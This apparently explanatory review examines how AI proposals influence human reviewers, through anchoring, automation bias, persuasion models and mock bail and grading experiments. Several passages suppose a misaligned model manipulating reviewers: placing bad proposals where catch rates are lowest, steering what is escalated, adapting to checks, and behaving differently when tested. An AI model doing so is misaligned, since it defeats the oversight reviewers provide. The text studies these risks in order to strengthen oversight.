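# Does seeing an AI's proposal sway the human who must approve it?

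## How human approval of AI proposals works, and how a proposal can sway it

Human approval is a widely used safeguard on AI systems. The system recommends a decision or action, called the *proposal*, and nothing happens until a person, called the *reviewer*, has looked at it and agreed. Doctors work this way with diagnostic software, judges with risk scores, and programmers with AI agents that ask before they delete a file. If the reviewer's decision departs from the proposal, it is called an *override*. Some organisations send every proposal to a reviewer. Others let the system decide most cases alone and send only the rest to a reviewer, which is called *escalation*.

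Suppose a loan officer at a bank is reviewing a small café's application for credit. The officer's screen reads "decline, 72% risk", where 72% is the system's estimate of the chance that the café will default. The decision takes effect only when the officer signs. The officer also has information the system lacked, from an hour's conversation with the owner and a catering contract that arrived after the system had computed the score.

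The bank can put this officer to work on this file in several ways:

- The officer judges alone, with no proposal on the screen.
- The officer sees the proposal first and then judges. This is *AI-first review*.
- The officer records a judgment, then sees the proposal, and may revise. This is *AI-second review*.
- The officer sees the proposal only on asking for it.
- The officer gets two buttons, approve and reject, with no room for a different risk figure or different loan terms.

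*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two main sequences AI-first and human-first. It cites experiments in which deciding before seeing the AI's answer made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, while seeing the answer first made them faster and more confident.

The formats also differ in how much they record for anyone checking the reviewer later. AI-second review records the officer's judgment before and after seeing the proposal, so the bank can compare the two. AI-first review records only one judgment, and a signed "decline" looks the same whether the officer worked through the file or glanced at the score. Recording only "approve" or "decline" also hides smaller shifts in judgment. If the proposal raises the officer's estimate of the risk from 12% to 18%, and the bank lends at anything up to 20%, the officer would approve the loan either way, so the record shows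 no influence.

### Anchoring

*Anchoring* occurs when the first number or answer people see pulls their later judgment toward it, even if it carries no information. In a classic experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

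Trivia questions with nothing at stake are weak evidence about professionals at work. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested the idea on German lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Englich (2006) describes the experiment in *Blind or Biased?*. Junior lawyers with some courtroom experience read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result into the questionnaire themselves. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months. When asked, 79% of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Yet the average sentence was 5.28 months after a demand of three months and 7.81 after a demand of nine, according to figures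 that Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) quote from the original paper in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. A six-month difference in the demand thus produced a difference of about two and a half months in the sentence. In a companion study, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience also gave longer sentences after a higher demand, even though they had been told plainly that the number was random.

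Psychologists disagree about why anchors sway people. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too early. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack favored the view that an anchor brings to mind evidence that supports it, because in their fourth study a high sentencing demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily. On that view, an officer who has read "72%" goes through the café's accounts and notices the late payments first. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* later reported a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, and its results fit Tversky and Kahneman's account better.

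Retellings of the wheel and dice experiments make it seem clearer than it is how far the results apply to AI. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology and remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random. The preregistered experiment similarly found that anchors have less influence when they are less informative about the question, and more when people are under mental load or the values are extreme. A credit score is informative, so it should move people more than the dice did, but some of that movement will be ordinary learning and only the rest will be bias. Random anchors rule out learning, but they reveal little about how large the bias is when the number is meaningful.

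### Automation bias, overreliance and algorithm aversion

Anchoring can happen without a machine, but *automation bias* means accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip that the software let through. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong output, as when the officer signs "decline" with a document on the desk that refutes the score. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks.

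Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, but their experiment shows why it helps to distinguish the two. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. Wrong AI output overturned correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%. Anchoring was a matter of degree and appeared across the estimates as a whole, with the AI's number influencing the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first number did. An officer can also show automation bias with no anchoring, by signing without forming any estimate.

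*Overreliance* means following advice when the reviewer would have done better not to, whatever the cause. It can result from anchoring, haste, or misplaced faith in the software, but also from a sensible habit of following a system that is usually right. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and nothing in the file reveals the errors, a careful officer will follow its advice in all five cases where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs the term with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice.

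*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting or discounting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even one that outperforms humans overall. A person can be averse to an algorithm and still be anchored by its advice. An officer who distrusts the software may reject its recommendation to decline, yet still estimate the café's risk as higher than they would have from the file alone.

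The *catch rate* is the share of bad proposals that reviewers reject, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore requires measuring both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they leave its correct output alone.

### Three routes from proposal to decision

Suppose that the officer, judging alone, puts the café's risk of default at 12%, and that a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a sound borrower. Lending then makes sense up to a risk of 20%, so the officer would approve. After seeing the AI's proposal, "decline, 72% risk", the officer declines. Three different things could explain the change.

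The proposal may have informed the officer. The score draws on thousands of past loans, while the officer has seen only a few dozen cafés, so the officer reasonably concludes that 12% was too optimistic and settles on 30%. The bank bought the system to inform officers in this way, and revising the estimate is good practice even if this café would have repaid.

The proposal may have shifted the officer's estimate without providing any relevant information, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the officer knows that the 72% is another applicant's score, which a clerk attached to the file. The score then carries no information about the café, so if the officer's estimate still rises to 30%, the rise is due to anchoring.

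Or the estimate may have stayed at 12% while "decline" became the safer choice for the officer's career. If the officer follows the system and the café would have thrived, nobody will ever know. If the officer overrides the system and the café defaults, there is a record with a name on it. The economists McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model of this situation. Write $c_I$ for the cost of refusing a good borrower and $c_{II}$ for the cost of a default. An officer who cares only about the bank's losses approves whenever the probability of default is at most

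$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}.$$

With costs of 1 and 4 that gives the 20% above. Now add a personal cost $\Delta$, which falls on the officer only after overriding a "decline" and then seeing the borrower default. The threshold becomes

$$p = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 5, the threshold drops to 10%. The officer still believes that the risk is 12% and that the bank ought to lend, but declines the loan. What the officer learned from the owner and the contract does not affect the decision.

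McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons why people might be reluctant to depart from a recommendation. The first is institutional, since people may fear audits and backlash. The second comes from behavioural economics. People feel a loss more sharply when they measure it against a reference point, and the recommendation may supply that point. They also cite Albright's study of bail, in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. People may also accept a proposal because correcting it takes effort. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-extracted emissions figures against tables in company reports. People corrected fewer errors when flagging one meant they had to do the extra work of correcting it.

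Learning and anchoring both change what the officer believes, whereas a personal cost changes how sure the officer must be before acting on that belief. Asking the officer for a risk estimate as well as a decision can therefore expose the personal cost, provided the officer answers candidly. Separating learning from anchoring is harder. Researchers often measure advice-taking with the *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance available:

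$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

An officer who goes from 12% to 30% after seeing 72% has a weight of 18/60, or 0.3, whether the officer reasoned soundly or was swayed by an irrelevant number. Rosbach and colleagues report that people on average move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and that moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. By that standard, most people give advice too little weight. But the standard doesn't apply when the source of the advice has aims of its own.

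### Manipulation

*Manipulation* is influence that serves an aim hidden from the reviewer or bypasses the reviewer's reasoning. Suppose the lending software overstates the risk of seasonal businesses because its training data came from a bad year. The café gets an undeserved score of 72%, and the officer turns it down. The owner has been wronged, but the officer hasn't been manipulated, because the score is the system's actual estimate, serves the purpose the officer thinks it serves, and can be challenged with better evidence. Now suppose the vendor has tuned the software to push cafés towards a rival lender that pays commission. This is manipulation even if the screen shows the same 72%, or shows only true statements but leaves out the catering contract, because the officer would read the proposal differently on learning what it was for.

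An honest score can anchor the officer, and anchoring bypasses reasoning, so the definition covers it. Yet it seems wrong to call this manipulation when nobody chose the number to sway the officer. The word begins to fit once someone does choose it for that purpose, or once a training process that rewards approvals favours whatever presentation wins them, even if no human intended this. A *misaligned model*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users do not want, could manipulate reviewers in either sense.

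Each kind of influence calls for a different remedy. If proposals mostly inform officers, the bank should improve the system's accuracy and tell officers where it tends to fail. If proposals anchor officers, their review is no longer an independent check. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are bad. Officers who catch 80% of them let 20 through. If seeing the proposal first cuts that rate to 40%, they let 60 through, and the files contain just as many signatures as before. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns of this "misleading appearance of robust human oversight". Hiding the proposal until the officer has recorded a view may reduce anchoring, but it will do little for an officer who knows the proposal is wrong and signs out of fear. That officer needs different rules about blame. Manipulation makes catch rates measured on honest mistakes unreliable,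 because a model with a hidden aim would put its bad proposals where officers are least likely to catch them.

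## Theory of when deferring is reasonable and when a reviewer is being steered

### Measures of influence

The weight of advice shows how far a person moved towards the advice. It means little without a standard for how far the person should have moved. Suppose the reviewer's and the AI's estimates are each right on average and their errors are independent. The blend with the smallest expected squared error then puts this weight on the advice:

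$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2},$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes of the reviewer's and the AI's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is a half. If the loan officer's estimates typically miss by 10 points and the software's by 5, it is 100/125, or 0.8. By that standard, the officer's weight of 0.3 on the café's score was too low. On another applicant's score, the best weight would be zero.

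Approve-or-reject decisions leave no distance to measure, so researchers can instead switch the advice at random and see how many decisions switch with it. The result is the *flip rate*:

$$\text{flip rate} = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{advice favours A}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{advice favours B}).$$

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, measured a flip rate of 72 percentage points in a trial where a coin flip set which of two defensible options an AI agent favoured. Participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, but some of that agreement was coincidence. If nobody chose an option to defy the agent, the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent happened to favour it half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement.

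The flip rate doesn't require a first judgment from the reviewer or a correct answer, so it works for judgment calls. But it measures every kind of influence, so good arguments raise it just as anchoring does.

Where there is a correct answer, signal detection theory can separate two reasons for a low catch rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Let $H$ be the catch rate and $F$ the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formulas:

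$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, *sensitivity*, is the reviewer's ability to tell bad proposals from good ones. The second, the *criterion*, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting. A higher value means that the reviewer approves more readily. Here are three invented reviewers:

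| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Sees the proposal, approves more readily | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Sees the proposal, discriminates less well | 60% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The catch rate drops from 80% to 60% in both lower rows. The reviewer in the middle row can still spot the problems and might respond to clearer instructions about what is at stake, while the reviewer in the bottom row needs more time or better information. Researchers who look only at accuracy can easily miss a shift in the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before answering yes, while accuracy stayed about the same.

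Approving readily can also be correct. The best policy is to reject only when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times likelier to come from a bad proposal than from a good one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{\text{stakes on a good proposal}}{\text{stakes on a bad proposal}}.$$

The stakes for each kind of proposal, good or bad, are the difference in value between handling it correctly and incorrectly. With nine good proposals for every bad one and equal stakes, $\beta^*$ is 9. If the stakes are nine times as high for a bad proposal, $\beta^*$ falls to 1. On this account, a reviewer over-relies only if they are more lenient than these odds and stakes justify.

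### When deferring is the best policy

Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time and the AI answers it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Over 1,000 cases they would do this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 675 | 75 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 225 | 25 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree in 300 cases, and the AI is right in 225 of them, or three in four. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and nothing identifies the cases where the reviewer does better, an unbiased reviewer should defer every time. Always deferring gives 900 right answers, compared with 750 for a reviewer who always insists, but it catches none of the AI's 100 errors.

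Whether the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's hardly matters here. However the errors overlap, the AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 150 more cases (900 minus 750) than the reverse.

So approving a wrong proposal does not by itself show that a reviewer is biased. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) trace a contradiction in earlier research to this point. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Many studies find that people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they didn't follow it often enough. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to these results, they find that the main loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, and they call it overreliance. Guo and colleagues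 instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. By that standard, the reviewer who approves all 100 wrong proposals has relied on the AI the right amount.

The review in this example also fails as a safeguard, because every decision would be the same without the reviewer.

Higher stakes can give the reviewer a reason to block proposals again. If approving a wrong proposal does more than three times as much harm as blocking a correct one, the reviewer should block whenever they disagree with the AI. This catches 75 of the 100 wrong proposals but also blocks 225 correct ones.

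A reviewer who knows which cases to contest spoils far fewer correct proposals. Suppose the reviewer's 75% accuracy is an average over two kinds of case. In 250 of the 1,000 cases, the reviewer has information the AI lacks, such as the café's catering contract, and is right 99% of the time. In the other 750, the reviewer is right only 67% of the time. A reviewer who can tell the two kinds apart should override in the first and defer in the second. This catches about 25 of the AI's errors, spoils two or three correct proposals and raises accuracy from 90% to a little over 92%.

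Two reviewers can thus override the AI equally often and get very different results. Guo and colleagues call the loss from deferring too much or too little *reliance loss*, and the loss from deferring in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment they reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even a perfect combination of the two judgments barely improved on the AI's alone, so always deferring would have been close to the best those participants could do.

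### Is following AI advice anchoring?

Some researchers have treated agreement with an AI as a direct measure of anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models a rational person as multiplying the odds suggested by the case file by the odds suggested by the AI's answer. In this model, an anchored person first raises the AI's odds to a power $\beta$ greater than 1 (unrelated to $\beta^*$), which gives the answer more weight than it deserves. The higher $\beta$ is, the more often the person will agree with the AI.

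In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match that figure. In the 36 test cases that followed, they reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which left it right only 58.3% of the time. Workers with 10 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time, and workers with 25 seconds disagreed 67% of the time. The researchers concluded that more time helps people adjust away from the anchor set by the AI's prediction.

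A second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that lacked three useful facts about each student. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI 60%. In cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, people working alone got 61.8% right, while the groups who saw the AI's answer got between 36% and 44%.

The economist's reply is that these people were using the information they had. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that the researchers told participants to expect the AI to be 85% accurate and then arranged for them to see that accuracy. Someone who believes that figure and is right about 62% of the time alone should defer in most disagreements.

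In the formula used by Rastogi and colleagues, an adviser who is right 85% of the time gives odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7, while one who is right 58.3% of the time gives odds of 1.4. Raising 1.4 to roughly the fifth power gives 5.7, so an unbiased worker who merely believed the experimenters would appear to have a $\beta$ of about 5.

Collins also notes that seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group. Any use of imperfect advice will help in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers had not preregistered the test of extra time, and the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero. We also can't tell from agreement whether a worker adjusted away from the AI's answer or accepted it by default unless something in the file stood out. Collins thinks that people more often move too far from the machine's answer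 than stay too close. In his reanalysis of data from Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could then change ten of them made the forecasts worse.

Collins is right that these experiments cannot establish anchoring, but they cannot rule it out either, since a worker might believe the 85% figure and still give the answer too much weight. To settle the question, an experiment has to control both how informative the advice is and what participants have reason to believe about it. Randomly assigning the advice shows whether it caused the change. If participants also know that the advice is random, they should give it no weight, and any movement towards it is bias. The German sentencing experiment came close to this by using dice, although the dice were loaded and the lawyers could not know that.

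In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled the first of these. Their AI advisers discussed two-option questions with participants and were always right, right half the time or always wrong. On such questions, an adviser who is right half the time is no more useful than a coin flip. One who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, if the listener knows to choose the opposite. Participants had to work out for themselves which kind they had. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed 67% of the advice from the adviser who was always right and 21% from the one who was always wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser who was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, but they had little reason to distrust it.

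Another option is to keep the advice honest and vary only when reviewers see it. Two groups get the same file and the same proposal, but one group sees the proposal before judging the file and the other sees it after recording a first answer. Both groups end up with the same information, so a difference in their final answers needs another explanation. The first group may be anchoring on the proposal, or the second may be reluctant to abandon the answer they recorded.

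### Bayesian persuasion

All of this assumes that the proposal is at worst mistaken. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that an adviser with its own aims can steer even a reviewer who reasons perfectly. The numbers in that example also fit a reviewer of AI proposals.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 proposals are safe. The reviewer approves any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the adviser, whom economists call the *sender*, gains from every approval. Without further information, the reviewer rejects everything, because each proposal has only a 30% chance of being safe. If the adviser discloses everything, the reviewer approves only the 300 safe ones.

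The sender can do better by choosing a disclosure rule in advance:

- It labels all 300 safe proposals "recommended".
- It gives the same label to three in seven of the unsafe ones, which is another 300.
- It labels the remaining 400 "unsafe".

A recommended proposal is now exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the reviewer approves it. The sender gets 600 of 1,000 proposals approved, and half of those are unsafe. The reviewer knows this but could not do better by rejecting them.

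The only limit on the sender is that the reviewer's beliefs must average out to the starting 30%. The best rule leaves the reviewer certain that the rejected proposals are unsafe and barely willing to approve the others. If $\mu$ is the share of safe proposals and $t$ the confidence the reviewer demands, with $\mu$ below $t$, then

$$P(\text{approve}) \times t + P(\text{reject}) \times 0 = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{approve}) = \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

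When $\mu$ is 0.3 and $t$ is 0.5, this gives 60%. A reviewer who required 90% confidence would approve a third of the proposals, and only one in ten of those would be unsafe.

The reviewer gains nothing from the arrangement, because approving 600 proposals and rejecting 400 leads to 700 correct decisions, the same number as rejecting all 1,000 unread. The arrangement isn't manipulation, at least as defined earlier, because the reviewer knows the sender's aim and reasons correctly about it.

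The result depends on strong assumptions. Both parties know that 30% of proposals are safe, the reviewer updates correctly, and a reviewer who is exactly undecided approves. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who does not know the share of safe proposals. Above all, the sender is committed to the rule and the reviewer knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is roughly true, such as drug trials whose design a company must register before it has any results. A deployed AI model could come close to meeting this assumption if its behaviour stayed fixed and auditors had measured how often its recommendations were unsafe. A model that behaves differently when tested would break it.

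Without commitment, a sender who could say anything after seeing the case would recommend every proposal, and a reviewer who understood this would ignore the recommendations. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication benefits the sender more than the committed rule. The sender can therefore get at most 60% of proposals approved, but this limit holds only if the reviewer understands the sender's strategy. A reviewer who wrongly believed that the sender recommended only safe proposals would approve all 1,000 if the sender recommended them all, and 700 of them would be unsafe.

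Even an adviser with mostly good aims can distort its advice when it isn't bound by a rule. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences about which project to choose but ignores the value of choosing none. The adviser favours projects that look better, even when another would be better for both of them. An AI agent trained to win approval might likewise propose a conventional repair instead of an odder one that would work better.

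An independent check protects the reviewer only until the sender adapts to it. Suppose the reviewer can run a test that exposes a fifth of the unsafe proposals and never flags a safe one. If the sender keeps to the original rule, the test removes 60 of the 300 unsafe approvals. But a sender who knows about the test can recommend 375 unsafe proposals instead of 300. The test then exposes 75 of them, and the reviewer again approves 300 safe and 300 unsafe proposals.

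### Average and selected catch rates

A catch rate measured in testing has the same weakness. Suppose a bank tests its officers with planted bad proposals and finds that they catch 80%. They might be catching 88% in nine cases out of ten and 8% in the tenth:

$$0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 80\%.$$

The 80% average catch rate holds only if bad proposals are spread across cases as they were in the test. If a model concentrates them in the tenth of cases where reviewers catch only 8%, 92 of every 100 get through instead of the 20 the bank expected. If it puts only half of them there, the overall catch rate is 48%. The difference grows with repeated attempts. If reviews are independent, the chance that ten bad proposals in a row all get through is about one in ten million at a constant catch rate of 80%, but 43% at 8%.

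A model can influence which cases a reviewer sees through its ordinary operation. An agent chooses what action to propose and how to divide a task into steps, and a system that settles most cases itself determines which ones to escalate. Training that rewards approvals could be enough to produce this influence, without any plan to deceive anyone.

The weak tenth may consist of cases in which the AI is usually far more accurate than the officer, so deferring is the sensible policy and the weakness need not come from bias or carelessness. A test with 100 bad proposals would include about ten such cases, and the officers would catch perhaps one of them. The bank would discover this weakness only if it sorted the results by the right feature of the cases, or had testers look for the kinds of proposal that officers almost never reject.

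## Laboratory experiments with mock bail, sentencing and grading decisions

A real court file doesn't show what the judge would have decided with a different risk score. In a mock case, the experimenter can change the score, or who supposedly produced it, and keep everything else the same. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Most are about bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the machine's advice is a simple statistical score. In newer experiments, from 2025 and 2026, people check finished work such as exam marks and extracted figures.

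### Risk scores for mock defendants

Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In an early experiment, 225 online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profiles and were right 54.2% of the time. Another third also saw the COMPAS scores and were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

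AI scores can influence people's ratings without changing their accuracy, and a second experiment measured this influence directly. The researchers lowered the COMPAS scores by three points for one group of participants and raised them by three points for another, keeping them between 0 and 10. The average risk rating for the same 40 defendants was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. By the researchers' index, the ratings moved 57% of the distance between the low and high scores.

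The researchers called this anchoring, but the workers thought the COMPAS scores were genuine, so they had reason to use them. They also had to answer on the program's own scale, with little guidance on what separates a 4 from a 6. Some may have copied how the program used the scale without changing their minds about the defendant. The experiment does show that these reviewers failed to undo a three-point error.

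The effect looks much weaker in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). In this experiment, 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, predicted whether each of 50 defendants from the same county would commit another crime, then saw a program's yes-or-no prediction and answered again. The researchers told them that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and 340 of those changes were towards the advice.

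The 7.6% figure understates the advice's influence, because participants already agreed with the program in 72% of cases and could not move towards it there. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 23% of the time. This was still too seldom, because participants were right 60.2% of the time on their own and, unless they could tell which of the program's predictions were wrong, should have switched in nearly every disagreement. With the advice, their accuracy rose only to 61.6%.

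In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had online workers predict risk for defendants and loan applicants, and tried several ways of presenting an algorithm's estimate. Almost all of these presentations made people more accurate. But people did not adjust their reliance to how well the algorithm was performing, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. In an earlier pretrial experiment, described in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen found that seeing the scores raised people's risk predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

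### Advice that changes how people weigh risk

Judges must weigh risk against a defendant's liberty, and public lenders must weigh it against applicants' need for money, so a better risk estimate may not lead to a better decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether an algorithm's advice changes how people weigh risk against these concerns, as well as how they estimate it. Their 2,140 online participants made decisions about either pretrial release or government loans for home improvement. The researchers measured how likely people were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at each level of perceived risk, then compared people who had seen the algorithm's estimate with people who had not.

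The algorithm made predictions more accurate in both settings, but it also changed how participants acted on a given level of perceived risk. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.

Participants in the loan experiment acted like the officer who still puts the café's risk at 12% but now declines the loan, except that they had no careers to protect. Green and Chen had predicted this change, reasoning that a risk score draws attention to risk and away from everything else. If they are right, a proposal can make decisions harsher even when it is accurate and the reviewer does not fear blame.

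Green and Chen summarise two earlier experiments on how risk assessments affect mock sentencing. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one after seeing an assessment. In the other, 340 judges became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Because both experiments recorded only the sentences, they cannot show whether the assessments changed the risk that participants perceived, the weight they gave it, or both.

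### Warnings about the machine

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to see COMPAS scores only with written warnings about the program's limits. In the first COMPAS experiment, one group saw the scores with one of these warnings, about possible bias against minority offenders. That group was right 53.5% of the time, and the group that saw only the scores was right 51.0% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

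Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases. The warnings changed people's confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not whether they granted bail. Putting the warnings in plain language or adding that the machine's accuracy was low made little difference. People followed the advice less when the researchers used strong graphic warnings, gave feedback and paid for correct answers. But the drop came where the advice was closer to the truth, so people relied on the machine less but became worse at judging when to follow it.

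A warning worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. The warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted, and 93% of those warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. It may have worked better because participants could spot some of the AI's mistakes by looking at the samples, whereas nothing in a bail file shows that a prediction about the next two years is wrong.

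### Checking marks and figures

The bail experiments don't show whether people would have responded the same way to advice from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

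Teachers corrected a harsh proposal less when it came from an AI. Their marks ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 points when the proposal came from a colleague. The difference is 14% in the plain averages and 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. When the proposal was lenient, the average distances were 1.81 points for an AI and 1.93 points for a colleague, a difference that chance could explain. That estimate is imprecise, but an analysis of both versions together also found that the AI label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

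A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points off. Teachers given a harsh proposal removed only about half of that error, whoever had supposedly made the proposal, even though they could work out the fair mark from the list in front of them. The AI label explains a small part of the remaining error. The rest might come from the influence of seeing any proposed mark or from how these teachers usually grade. The experiment cannot separate the two because every teacher saw a proposal.

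The researchers' explanation of the effect is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more capable than the colleague. But teachers rated the AI as less capable than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after they had marked the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

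Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures provides the clearest example of people intervening too much. A week earlier, about 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who disliked AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the correct ones. Those who liked AI let more errors through.

Much of this difference looks like a difference in criterion, the signal detection term for how readily someone rejects a figure, since the sceptics rejected more of both the correct and the wrong figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours people who reject readily. If the system were usually right, the same reviewers would override many correct figures.

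Requiring people to supply the right value made them correct fewer errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

### Why the results differ

The contrast between the COMPAS ratings and the bail predictions probably arises partly because yes-or-no answers hide small shifts in judgment. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results fit this explanation: the same warnings changed estimates of likelihood but did not change bail decisions.

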